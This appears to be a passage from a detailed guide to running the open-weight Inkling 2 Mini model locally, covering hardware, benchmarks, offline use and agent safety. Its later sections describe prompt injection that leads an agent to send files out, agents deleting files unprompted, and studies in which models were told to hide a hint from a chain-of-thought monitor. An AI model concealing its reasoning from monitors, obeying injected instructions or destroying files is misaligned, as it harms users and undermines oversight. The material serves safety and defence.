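vLLM users choose this share of memory themselves, and that is what makes a second model practical. Devashish (2026), in *Two Qwen3 Models on One DGX Spark*, moved away from Ollama partly because it has no such budget for each program. Devashish's agents run on a workstation and send their requests over the home network to the Spark. The workstation stays responsive while the Spark does the heavy work.

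Loading the model can briefly take more memory than running it. *Inkling on Two DGX Sparks* describes an attempt to load Inkling-Small, a much larger model from the same lab, on a pair of Sparks. Free memory fell from 107 GB to less than 5 GB, and a safety program shut vLLM down. A patch that released memory after each piece of the model loaded solved the problem. The Mini is unlikely to have this problem on an otherwise empty Spark, but it might if loaded alongside a large model.

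A 64 GB Spark can also serve the Mini to four users. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) links to an earlier report saying that StorageReview found Dell's 64 GB and 128 GB machines equally fast until the smaller one ran out of its 58.8 GB of usable memory. Anand's 46 GB fits within that limit. A second 27-billion-parameter model would need at least another 15 GB, so one of the two would need a smaller cache.

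### Compared with Macs

The M5 Ultra column refers to a 96 GB machine running an 8-bit file, except for the Tom's Hardware price, which is for a 256 GB model. The EXO figures come from the company itself.

| | DGX Spark | M3 Max MacBook Pro | M5 Max MacBook Pro | M5 Ultra Mac Studio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price | $4,999 (64 GB) or $6,995 (128 GB) | no longer sold new | $7,000 to $10,000 (128 GB) | $12,299 (256 GB) |
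| One request, tokens a second | 101 to 112 | 59.5 to 74.5 | 125 (EXO) | 56.2 to 83.4; 210 (EXO) |
| Four requests, total | 195.7 | 98 | not measured | not measured |
| Reading 32,000 tokens | 9.7 seconds | about 35 seconds | 18 seconds (EXO) | 11 seconds |
| Works without a socket | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The Spark's lead over the M5 Ultra in writing speed is unlikely to last. Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio* gives the Mac's bandwidth as 1.2 TB a second, more than four times the GB10's. At that bandwidth, the Mac could write about 185 tokens a second with the official weights and no drafting, more than twice the 83 that independent users have measured.

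Tom's Hardware's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* shows other models running faster on the M5 Ultra than on the DGX Spark, in tests that included the dense Qwen3.8-27B. Neither article includes tests of Inkling 2 Mini, which benefits less from memory bandwidth than a dense model does.

Jeffrey Kampman's older Tom's Hardware article, *Exploring Apple Silicon’s local AI performance with the Mac Studio*, compares three other models in llama.cpp on the GB10 and on an M4 Max, which has exactly twice the GB10's memory bandwidth. The M4 Max generated text 1.8 times as fast as the GB10 with a dense model, 1.5 times as fast with gpt-oss-120b, and only 1.25 times as fast with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the closest of the three to the Mini. The GB10 processed prompts faster with that Qwen model, and its lead was larger on long prompts.

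Tom's Hardware tested a job with about 33,000 tokens of earlier context, a 2,048-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer. The GB10 generated the answer more slowly than the M4 Max, but it finished the whole job well before the M4 Max and used less energy. Coding agents do a lot of this kind of work, such as reading several files and an error message, then writing a short command.

The same trade-off appears with the Mini, even if we accept EXO's figures for the M5 Max. After a 32,000-token prompt, the Spark would start its answer almost nine seconds before the MacBook, but the MacBook would then generate each token about two milliseconds faster. The Spark would finish first unless the answer was longer than about 4,500 tokens. After such a long prompt, both machines would probably generate tokens more slowly than these estimates assume.

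Tom's Hardware reported that the M4 Max Mac Studio under load was barely louder than Dell's GB10 machine at idle. *Dell's version of the DGX Spark fixes pain points* describes the Dell as quieter than Nvidia's own box and less prone to overheating.

### Which machine for which user

Anyone who wants to run the model on a train or plane needs a MacBook Pro. It's also the better buy for someone who needs a new computer anyway, because the price includes a screen, keyboard and battery. Inkling 2 Mini runs comfortably in 48 GB, so it doesn't need the 128 GB that makes the M5 Max so expensive. Someone who already owns a Mac with 32 GB or more is better off trying the model there before spending $4,999 on a second machine.

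The Spark makes more sense for a household or small team that shares one model, and for someone who keeps several agents busy with long prompts. It can serve people whose laptops can't run the Mini, as long as they can connect to it over a network. It also suits developers who will later move their work to Nvidia servers, whom the article on Dell's machine describes as its real market. Setting it up takes more work than running one Ollama command.

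Companies that buy several Sparks usually want to run something bigger than the Mini. *How and Why We Bought 4x DGX Sparks* (Ellis, 2026) explains that OpenFaaS, a small software company, already ran a 27-billion-parameter model on a fast Nvidia card. The company bought the Sparks to run much larger models, such as DeepSeek's, without sending its code to a cloud provider. These models work more slowly but need less supervision. Ellis still found the third and fourth machines hard to justify.

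An M5 Ultra is hard to recommend for this model at current speeds. Its 256 GB of memory is useful for models ten times the size of the Mini, and a buyer who wants to run those can also run the Mini.

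## What it has built offline, and what it can do without a connection

The evidence on Inkling 2 Mini's quality is three demonstrations and a longer list of test scores, most of them from Thinking Machines Lab and its partners. Outsiders have also run a broad evaluation and a game-building test, but neither was done on a laptop.

### The flight simulator

Thinking Machines Lab's researchers took a MacBook Pro with an M5 Pro chip and 48 GB of memory on a flight. They put it in airplane mode and had Inkling 2 Mini build a flight simulator, which took a few minutes. The lab published a screen recording with a phone video inset, and put the simulator on its website, where anyone with a desktop browser can fly it.

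Most of the recording plays at 15 times normal speed, with a timer that shows the real time. At that rate a five-minute build lasts 20 seconds on screen, so a viewer who misses the timer could easily overestimate the model's speed.

The lab's description of the demonstration doesn't include the prompt, the number of attempts, or the software setup, such as the inference engine, the reasoning effort and whether DSpark was used. So outsiders can judge the finished simulator but can't rerun the test.

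The timing is plausible. The earlier estimate for an M5 Pro with oMLX was about 46 tokens a second. At that speed, the model could write about 14,000 tokens in five minutes, which is enough for some reasoning and a simple browser game of several hundred lines, but leaves little time for debugging.

The demonstration shows that the model can build a playable simulator on a laptop with no connection, but it is very weak evidence of how often the model would succeed. If only 20% of attempts worked, someone who tried ten times would have an 89% chance of getting at least one simulator to film. Even a success on the first attempt would be weak evidence, since a model with a 5% success rate will sometimes succeed on its first try.

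The lab also chose the task. A flight simulator is a familiar kind of program, though it looks impressive. It can also have slightly wrong physics and still be fun to fly, whereas a program that calculates someone's taxes has to be right.

### The pixel town and the weather app

Constantin reports that in another of the lab's demonstrations, a single offline MacBook ran all 20 villagers of a pixel town that the model had built. Presumably the model decided what each villager did. Constantin doesn't say which MacBook the lab used, what the prompts were, or how often the villagers acted.

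The more often the villagers acted, the more demanding the demonstration was. An M3 Max wrote a combined 98 tokens a second when handling four requests at once. At that speed, a round with 100 tokens per villager would take about 20 seconds, and a round in which each villager reasoned for 1,000 tokens before moving would take more than three minutes. Mistakes also matter little in the town, because a villager who wanders off in an odd direction doesn't break anything.

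According to RigBase, EXO Labs announced on X that Inkling 2 Mini had built a weather app on an M5 Ultra Mac Studio, a desktop rather than a laptop, 1.8 times faster than Claude Sonnet 5.5, a hosted model from Anthropic. The app was native, meaning written for the operating system rather than for a browser. As with its speed figures, EXO has not published a write-up, so outsiders can't rerun the prompt or compare the two apps.

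The speed claim is surprising because the Mini usually writes far more than Sonnet. It averaged about 152,000 output tokens per task in an outside evaluation, Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026). Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort averaged about 31,000 on the same company's index, according to *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). To finish 1.8 times faster while writing five times as much, the Mini would have to generate tokens almost nine times as fast. If the Mini ran at the 210 tokens a second that EXO reported, Sonnet would have run at only about 24, which is very slow for a hosted model. More likely, the app took the Mini unusually few tokens, or Sonnet was working at a higher effort.

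The result also depends on EXO's unreleased engine. Independent users have measured at most 83 tokens a second on an M5 Ultra. If the Mini spent most of its time generating text, it would take about 2.5 times as long at that speed, and Sonnet would finish first.

EXO added that the app was 11 times cheaper "at API pricing". That figure compares the fees for two hosted models and excludes the price of the Mac.

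### The closest thing to an outside test

No outsider seems to have repeated any of these demonstrations and published the results. Caveman's *Introducing Caveling-2-Mini* (2026) describes the most similar test. Caveman makes a modified version of the model that reasons more briefly, so it has an interest in making the original look slow. But it published its prompts and counted the time spent on failures.

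Caveman first asked the original model for a playable 2D role-playing game in a single web page, with no outside code. It then asked for a 3D version with the same rules, built with the graphics library Three.js. Each game had to pass two checks:

- An automated browser looked for errors, a picture that filled the window and controls that responded.
- A person played the game and checked the starting position, the camera and whether the player could walk through walls.

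When a game failed, Caveman sent the errors or the player's notes back to the model until it fixed the problems. The original Inkling 2 Mini took 336,715 tokens and 41.3 minutes to complete both games.

Those 41 minutes were on RTX PRO 6000 hardware, which averaged 136 tokens a second. At 46 tokens a second, an M5 Pro would need about two hours for the same output. The lab's researchers got their simulator in a few minutes, so the model must have generated far fewer tokens. They may have asked for something simpler, lowered the reasoning effort or accepted the first version that worked.

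Caveman's modified model finished the two games with 167,655 tokens in 19.5 minutes. This was one pair of tasks with one random seed, and Caveman presents it as an illustration. Caveman also reports results on nine benchmarks, including some with very long texts. With reasoning effort at "xhigh", the modified model wrote 43% fewer reasoning tokens than the original and was about as accurate. At low effort, it wrote 26% fewer reasoning tokens but kept only 95.6% of the original's accuracy.

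In one of Caveman's examples, the task was to write a very simple program that counts how many items in a small grid have enough "likes". The original model used 778 tokens of reasoning, in which it misread a sample grid, got the wrong total, recounted, and drafted the whole program before writing it out again as the answer. The modified model used 48, and both programs were correct. At 46 tokens a second, the difference is about 16 seconds.

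### What the coding scores measure

Benchmarks count failures as well as successes, so they are better evidence of reliability than a chosen demonstration. The main published scores for Inkling 2 Mini are:

| Test | What the model has to do | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Complete software tasks as an agent | 48.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | Fix difficult problems in existing software projects | 77.9% |
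| SWE-bench Verified | Fix problems in existing software projects | 79.2% |
| MCP Atlas | Choose and use outside tools to complete a task | 82.7% |
| DeepSearchQA | Answer questions that need extended web research | 85.3% |
| ScreenSpot Pro | Find things on a computer screen | 76.5% |
| OmniDocBench | Read the contents of documents | 92.8% |

Ollama lists all of these scores except the one for SWE-bench Pro, which Constantin and Unsloth report from the lab. The lab also reports 46.5% on the Vals Index v2.2. TrustList says the lab ran the tests in its model card itself.

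The model had the leading score on DeepSWE but still failed slightly more than half the tasks. Anyone who gives it a similar job on a laptop should expect to check the result and often to start again.

The hard version of SWE-bench Pro has only 51 tasks. A single run can't score 77.9%, because solving 39 tasks gives 76.5% and solving 40 gives 78.4%. The lab must therefore have averaged at least four runs, the smallest number that can produce this score (159 successes in 204 attempts). Repeating the same tasks doesn't make the set more varied. If the 51 tasks are a random sample of similar problems, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way.

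The lab warns in a note under its coding charts that "evaluation setups vary by model". A coding agent's score depends partly on the software around the model, which controls the files the model sees, the tools it can use and how long it can keep working. A better setup could explain a lead of a few points over another model, but a 20-point gap would be harder to explain that way.

The scores are also for the official weights, presumably run with plenty of memory. A 32 GB Mac has room for much less context, so an agent may do worse there even with the same weights.

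### The comparison with Qwen3.8-27B

Qwen3.8-27B is the Mini's closest rival. It is a dense model with almost the same number of parameters, and it also fits on a 32 GB Mac in a 4-bit version.

The lab says the Mini beats every comparable model on DeepSWE and SWE-bench Pro v2, and trails only Qwen3.8-27B on some other coding tests. According to Hugging Face's launch post, the Mini won 32 of 48 benchmarks against Qwen, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. By that count, at least one of the four matched or beat it on the other 16. らぼまる's *Thinking Machines Lab、Inkling 2 Miniを公開* (2026) quotes the count but treats it as the developer's claim.

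Artificial Analysis ran its own tests, so its comparison is the most useful one here. It tests models on subjects including coding, automation, research-level physics and factual knowledge, and combines many of the results into an Intelligence Index. Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 (20.1 in the lab's announcement), the same rounded score as Nanbeige4.3-33B and Qwen3.8-27B at its "xhigh" effort setting. The much larger Inkling 2 Small scored 31.

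The two small models are therefore about equal overall, though the Mini is probably better at some kinds of agentic coding. Unsloth's description of the Mini as "surpassing Qwen3.8-27B" is too broad, even for agentic work, because Qwen is ahead on some of the coding tests the lab itself reports. For a laptop user, the Mini's clearest advantage is its speed.

The Mini loses part of that advantage by writing more. Artificial Analysis found that it used about 38% more output tokens than Qwen, which averaged 110,000 per task. This seems to conflict with the lab's claim that looping lets the model reach the right answer "with fewer tokens", but the lab may be comparing the Mini with versions of itself that loop less. In the lab's experiments with the research variant, the written reasoning became shorter as loops increased. Constantin reports that a version without loops needed 140% more computation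 at run time to match the looped one. Neither result shows that the Mini writes less than another company's model.

Artificial Analysis estimates that the Mini still uses about 2.8 times less computation than Qwen for the same score. It describes the measure as active parameters multiplied by tokens, but multiplying its published averages gives a ratio of about 3.6, so the estimate must include something else. Both ratios are smaller than the fivefold difference in active parameters.

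### "Six times cheaper" refers to hosted prices

Constantin's article repeats a finding that the Mini is six times cheaper per task than Qwen. It comes from Artificial Analysis, which calculated $0.59 per index task for the Mini and $3.53 for Qwen. The Mini's figure uses the lab's prices for running the model on its own servers:

| Type of token | Price per million |
| --- | --- |
| Input | $0.15 |
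| Input already in the server's cache | $0.015 |
| Output | $0.50 |

None of these charges applies to a copy running on a MacBook, whose owner pays only for the computer and the electricity. A laptop drawing 50 watts for 43 minutes uses 0.036 kilowatt-hours, which costs less than one cent at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Qwen might take longer and use a few cents' worth of electricity, but the difference wouldn't matter to most people.

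The hosted cost also shows how much input these tasks require. At $0.50 per million, the 152,000 output tokens cost about 8 cents, so the other 51 cents must be for input. That covers 3.4 million tokens if none were in the cache, and more if some were. Totals this high are normal for agents, which resend the conversation at every step. A local engine therefore needs to keep its KV cache between steps. Otherwise, an M3 Max that processes 921 tokens a second would spend at least an hour processing input.

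Artificial Analysis also found the Mini about four times faster per task, at 9.0 minutes against 38.2 for Qwen. These times don't carry over to a laptop either. If the model wrote its output in one stream, it must have averaged at least 280 tokens a second, well above any speed that independent users have measured on a Mac or DGX Spark. This table shows how long it would take to write 152,000 tokens at the speeds in earlier sections:

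| Machine | Tokens a second | Writing time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M5 Pro, estimated | 46 | 55 minutes |
| M3 Max, oMLX | 59.5 to 74.5 | 34 to 43 minutes |
| DGX Spark, Anand's setup | 101 | 25 minutes |

An M3 Max running the Mini would therefore take about as long as the hosted version of Qwen did. Qwen would probably take longer than the Mini on the same Mac. With every weight at 4.5 bits and no drafting model, memory bandwidth would limit Qwen to about 26 tokens a second, so its 110,000 tokens would take at least 70 minutes. A good drafting model could remove much of the difference.

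Saving money is a poor reason to buy a machine for this model. A 64 GB DGX Spark costs $4,999, which would pay for about 8,500 of these tasks at the lab's hosted prices. Generating the output for that many tasks would take the Spark almost five months of nonstop running. GPT-6 Luna, a hosted model from OpenAI, is better and even cheaper. At maximum effort, it scored 28 on the same index and cost $0.15 per task.

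### Local, offline and without search

A model runs locally when its calculations happen on the user's own machine. That machine can still be online, so a local agent can search the web, download software packages or get a forecast from a weather service.

Working offline means the machine has no connection at all, so the model, the agent and everything they use must already be on the disk.

Without search, the model can get information only from its weights and from the text and images the user supplies. The same is true of a hosted model with its search tool switched off, even though that model is online.

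The flight simulator is evidence for all three, because the model built it on a disconnected laptop without looking anything up. The weather app is evidence only for running locally, since EXO did not indicate that the Mac was offline. The model can write a weather app on a Mac in airplane mode, but the finished app needs a connection to get a forecast.

Most coding benchmarks measure skills the model could still use offline, as long as the project's files are on the disk. DeepSearchQA measures web research and BrowseComp tests finding obscure facts online, so the model's scores on them, including its 85.3% on DeepSearchQA, don't show how well it answers questions without a connection. The lab reports that the Mini leads open-weight models of similar size on both benchmarks and on MCP Atlas. For MCP Atlas, the effect of losing the connection depends on the tool. A program that reads files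 on the laptop still works, but one that checks an online calendar doesn't.

### Why looping doesn't help with facts

Any fact the model can recall without looking it up must be stored in its weights. Looping reuses the same weights, so it gives the model more steps to work with what it has learned but no extra room to store facts. The lab thinks knowledge depends mostly on the total number of parameters, and the model's 26.4 billion is small by current standards.

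The same limit applies to images. Extra loops didn't raise the research variant's scores on SimpleVQA and WorldVQA, two benchmarks of factual questions about pictures. Results on OmniDocBench suggest that the Mini is good at reading text in images, such as the words on a sign, but a traveller shouldn't rely on the model to identify a landmark.

This is hard even for Inkling 2 Small, which has 22 times as many parameters as the Mini. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, it attempted 53% of the questions and got 34% of all the questions right, so more than a third of its attempts failed. The lab says the Mini's result is in line with those of other models its size. If factual knowledge depends on size, as the lab believes, the Mini should have considerably less of it than Inkling 2 Small.

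A wrong answer is also harder to catch offline. A made-up date looks like a real one, and without a connection neither the user nor the model can look it up. Online, the user can check a date in a few seconds, and the model may check it without being asked.

### What still works on a plane

The model is most useful offline when the user brings the facts. These are the likely results for some common tasks, judging from the model's scores and its known limits:

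| Task | In airplane mode |
| --- | --- |
| Writing a small, self-contained program or game | Works, perhaps after several corrections |
| Fixing a bug in an existing project | Works if the project's packages are on the disk |
| Finding a date in a saved contract | Works if the text fits in memory |
| Reading a scanned form or a screenshot | Works |
| Explaining a well-known idea | Usually works, but details need checking |
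| Answering questions about less famous people or places | Unreliable |
| Finding current prices, news or timetables | Doesn't work without saved copies |

Saved documents can replace some of what search provides. Looping helps with long texts, so the design is well suited to using documents in the context. A folder of manuals, or a downloaded copy of Wikipedia with a program to search it, would help more than a higher reasoning effort. Documents in the context have to fit in memory, so a program that finds the few relevant pages is better than one that gives the model the whole collection.

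Programmers need to download more than the model before going offline. Software projects often depend on hundreds of packages, and an agent can't download a missing one during a flight. An agent that usually searches the web for unfamiliar errors also needs the documentation on disk. Even a small browser game will show nothing in airplane mode if it loads Three.js from the internet, but it will work if it loads a copy from its own folder.

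The coding agent may also need a connection, for example to sign in or check for updates. The simplest precaution is to turn off Wi-Fi at home and have the agent complete one whole task, including running the program it has written.

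## Supervising an agent that runs on your own machine

Someone who runs Inkling 2 Mini on a MacBook doesn't have to trust a company with their prompts, but also loses the supervision a company could provide. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* points out that a host can monitor how people use a model, keep guardrails in place and revoke access. On a private laptop, these safeguards exist only if the owner sets them up.

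| | Hosted model | Model on the user's own machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who else can read the prompts | The company that hosts it | Anyone with access to the machine |
| What can stop a harmful request | The company's filters and the model's own refusals | The model's own refusals |
| Who looks for misuse | The company | The owner, if anyone |
| Who can withdraw the model | The company | Nobody, once people have copies |
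| Who installs a corrected version | The company | The owner |

Running the model locally improves privacy but leaves the user responsible for safety. Even if the model sends no data over the internet, it can delete a file that has no backup.

### When data still leaves the machine

An agent with online tools is the main exception to the privacy of running a model locally. If a lawyer asks the agent whether a clause in a confidential contract is enforceable, the contract stays on the Mac, but the agent may search the web for the clause's wording, perhaps with a client's name in the query. The lab relies on search to make up for the Mini's limited knowledge, so the setup that answers factual questions best is also the least private. For confidential work, the user can switch off the agent's web tools or the Mac's Wi-Fi.

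Web access also exposes an agent to prompt injection, in which a web page contains instructions meant for AI agents, such as to open a file and send its contents somewhere. This can work because the model receives the page and the user's request as parts of the same text and may not distinguish the page's instructions from the user's. It is safer not to give an agent private files and web access in the same session.

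Many agents save their conversations to disk. If the folder containing them syncs to a cloud service, the prompts end up on that service's servers even though the model runs locally.

### Deleted and overwritten files

The Inkling 2 Mini model card warns that tool use may delete or overwrite files without confirmation. Any confirmation step has to come from the agent program that carries out the model's commands, so users should check that program's settings before giving it real work.

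Memory limits make such mistakes more likely. When a long session outgrows the context that fits on a 32 GB Mac, the agent may drop an early instruction such as "don't touch the photos folder".

Even a rare mistake becomes likely over enough commands. At a hypothetical rate of one destructive mistake per 1,000 commands, a user who ran 20 jobs of 50 commands each would have a 63% chance of losing something important at least once. A regular user could reach 1,000 commands within weeks.

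The simplest precaution is to start the agent in a folder that contains only copies of the files it needs. However, its commands normally run with all the user's permissions, so they can still reach other folders. A separate macOS account without administrator rights gives better protection, because programs running in it can't normally change the files in the owner's account. It also takes almost no extra memory.

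A virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own disk, separates the agent from the user's files more thoroughly. It needs several gigabytes of memory. The earlier budget left only about 2 GB spare on a 32 GB Mac, but a 48 GB Mac has room. The model should stay outside the virtual machine, where it can use the graphics chip at full speed, while the agent and the copied files go inside.

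Backups need to be somewhere the agent can't reach. Programmers often rely on Git to record earlier versions of a project, but Git usually keeps that history inside the project folder, so a command that deletes the folder deletes the history too. An external drive, or a USB stick on a plane, works if the user unplugs it before the agent starts.

Many agents can ask for approval before they run a command. Someone who gets 50 requests an hour will soon approve them without reading them, so it makes sense to let the agent read files in its folder freely and ask only before it deletes, overwrites, installs or sends something. Approval isn't a complete safeguard, because a harmless-looking command can start a script that deletes files.

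### Keeping the server private

The model's server should accept requests only from the same computer, unless other machines need it. Sawfwair's *Inkling-Small MLX mixed 2-bit*, the page for a compressed version of an earlier Inkling model, shows how to connect the agent OpenClaw to a server at 127.0.0.1, an address other computers can't reach. The set-up command on that page includes the option `--accept-risk`, and users should find out which risks they are accepting before they run it.

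Other instructions use the address 0.0.0.0, which makes the server listen on every network the machine is connected to. Hugging Face's *Fix thinking bug in jinja template*, a page for a different model, uses this address in its SGLang command. The command runs the server in a Docker container, an isolated environment for a program, and opens port 30000 to the outside with `-p 30000:30000`. Changing this to `-p 127.0.0.1:30000:30000` limits access to the same computer.

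On café Wi-Fi, a stranger who found a model server left open could use the model and slow it down. A stranger who got access to the agent's server could do much more harm, because the agent can run commands.

A DGX Spark that serves a household has to accept requests from other machines. One solution is an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that makes the Spark's server appear at a local address on a laptop. The server can then keep listening only on 127.0.0.1, and people need an account on the Spark to use the server.

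### More reasoning that nobody can read

A user can also supervise an agent by reading its chain of thought. If the model writes that it will empty a folder to make room, the user can stop it first. This works best when the model has to write its reasoning down. A model can do only a limited amount of computation on each token, so for a hard problem it writes out intermediate results and reads them back. The Mini makes 48 layer passes per token instead of 24, so it can do more reasoning before it needs to write anything.

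Thinking Machines Lab measured this effect using its research variant. It used the time horizon, a metric for AI agents introduced by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. An agent's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the agent can complete at a given success rate, as emptysqua.re explains in a review of METR's paper. One task in that review, speeding up a Python program with a graphics chip, takes a specialist about eight hours.

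The lab's version of the test allowed no written reasoning. The variant's time horizon was 16 seconds with one pass through the looped layers and 37 seconds with three. These are the times a person would need for the tasks, and the model can answer much faster. A 37-second task might be a short piece of mental arithmetic or working out what a few lines of code do. That is far too short to plan an elaborate deception in one go, but long enough to choose which of two files to overwrite.

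The variant's written reasoning became shorter with more loops but stayed legible. That is reassuring, although legible reasoning can still leave out the real reason for a decision. In tests of sabotage by agents, the variant's results showed no upward trend as the lab added loops, but users can't tell from this how common sabotage was to begin with.

The lab used the variant for these experiments because it allows cleaner comparisons between different numbers of loops. The results are good evidence about the effect of looping, but weaker evidence about Inkling 2 Mini, which was trained separately. The Mini also uses three passes, so its time horizon without written reasoning may be close to 37 seconds.

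Outside researchers have tested other looped models. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) studied ByteDance's Ouro models, which normally run four loops. In some tests, the researchers gave the model the correct answer, presented as the user's guess, and told it to hide that it was using the hint. Another model then read the chain of thought and judged whether it revealed the hint's role. On logic problems, the smaller Ouro model's score for revealing it fell from 77.9% with four loops to 41.8% with eight. Scores also fell on science and engineering questions but stayed fairly stable on the other five tasks.

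Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth, and found no evidence that the looped models were systematically harder to monitor. It would therefore be premature to choose Qwen3.8-27B over the Mini just for more faithful written reasoning.

Ordinary models are also getting better at reasoning without writing out their steps. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that models that predict text better before fine-tuning can later do more without a chain of thought. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports the same pattern and a similar effect from some architecture changes. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they improve, though it calls its measures imperfect.

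For a laptop owner, the amount of text may be a bigger problem than what is missing from it. The Mini generated about 152,000 tokens per task in Artificial Analysis' tests, or around 114,000 words, which would take a person eight hours to read at 240 words a minute. Lowering the reasoning effort shortens the text but also gives the user less to check.

A second model could read the agent's transcripts. Wang and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B as their judge, and on the logic task it and two stronger models all agreed in over 90% of cases. Their judge was looking for something specific, which is much easier than spotting any possible problem. A 32 GB Mac can't hold Qwen and the Mini in memory together, but the Mini could check its own transcripts in a fresh conversation. An M3 Max would take about three minutes to process 152,000 tokens, and could do it in pieces if memory is short. However, a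 model checking its own work may miss the same mistakes it missed while doing the work.

For most people, checking the agent's actions is better than reading its reasoning. A list of the commands it ran and the files it changed is much shorter, and it includes deleted files even if the model wrote nothing about them.

### How the lab decides what to release

Nobody can recall a model from the laptops that hold it, so the lab has to do its safety testing before release. Its policy is to choose the most open option the evidence supports at each step. A model might start with a few users on the lab's servers, move to monitored public access and fine-tuning, and end with open weights, though not every model has to reach that last stage.

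Thinking Machines describes three kinds of tests for its first models, Inkling and Inkling-Small:

- The lab tested them for dangerous knowledge and misuse, including questions about weapons and cyberattacks.
- Four outside organisations tested them before release. Apollo Research, for example, looked for scheming and sabotage.
- The lab trained versions that would comply with harmful requests, and checked whether they were more capable of causing harm than other open models.

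The third kind matters most for open weights, because users can alter a downloaded model, including its safety training. The lab concluded that the first Inkling models were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

Thinking Machines Lab at first offered only hosted access to Inkling 2 Small and planned to release the weights after outside testing. It released the Mini's weights and hosted version on the same day. According to TrustList, the lab's model card reports safety tests that the company ran itself and a study of whether people can still monitor the chain of thought.

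The lab argues that open release spreads control over AI beyond a few companies and lets people inspect and change a model's built-in assumptions. Open release also helps safety research. When Wang and colleagues ran their experiments, Ouro was the only open model family they knew of that reasoned well and let them vary the number of loops. The lab has now published another model with adjustable loops, so outsiders can repeat the lab's monitoring tests rather than rely on its reported results.

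The case against releasing weights is that criminals can download the same model, with no host to notice what they do with it. People also disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more. A model that finds security flaws helps companies repair their software, but it also helps attackers target the many computers whose owners haven't installed the repair. The lab considers this question unsettled and says that releasing weights indiscriminately would be unsafe. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues for a tiered system, with stricter conditions for more advanced models.

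The case for releasing Inkling 2 Mini looks stronger. Qwen3.8-27B, which was already available, is about as capable overall, and Inkling 2 Small, which anyone with enough hardware can run, is more capable. The Mini mainly adds convenience, which the lab's policy also counts as a possible risk, since a model that runs on a laptop is easier to misuse than one that needs $14,000 of equipment. But when each new model is compared with those already public, every release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small steps could lead to a model that nobody would have approved in one step.
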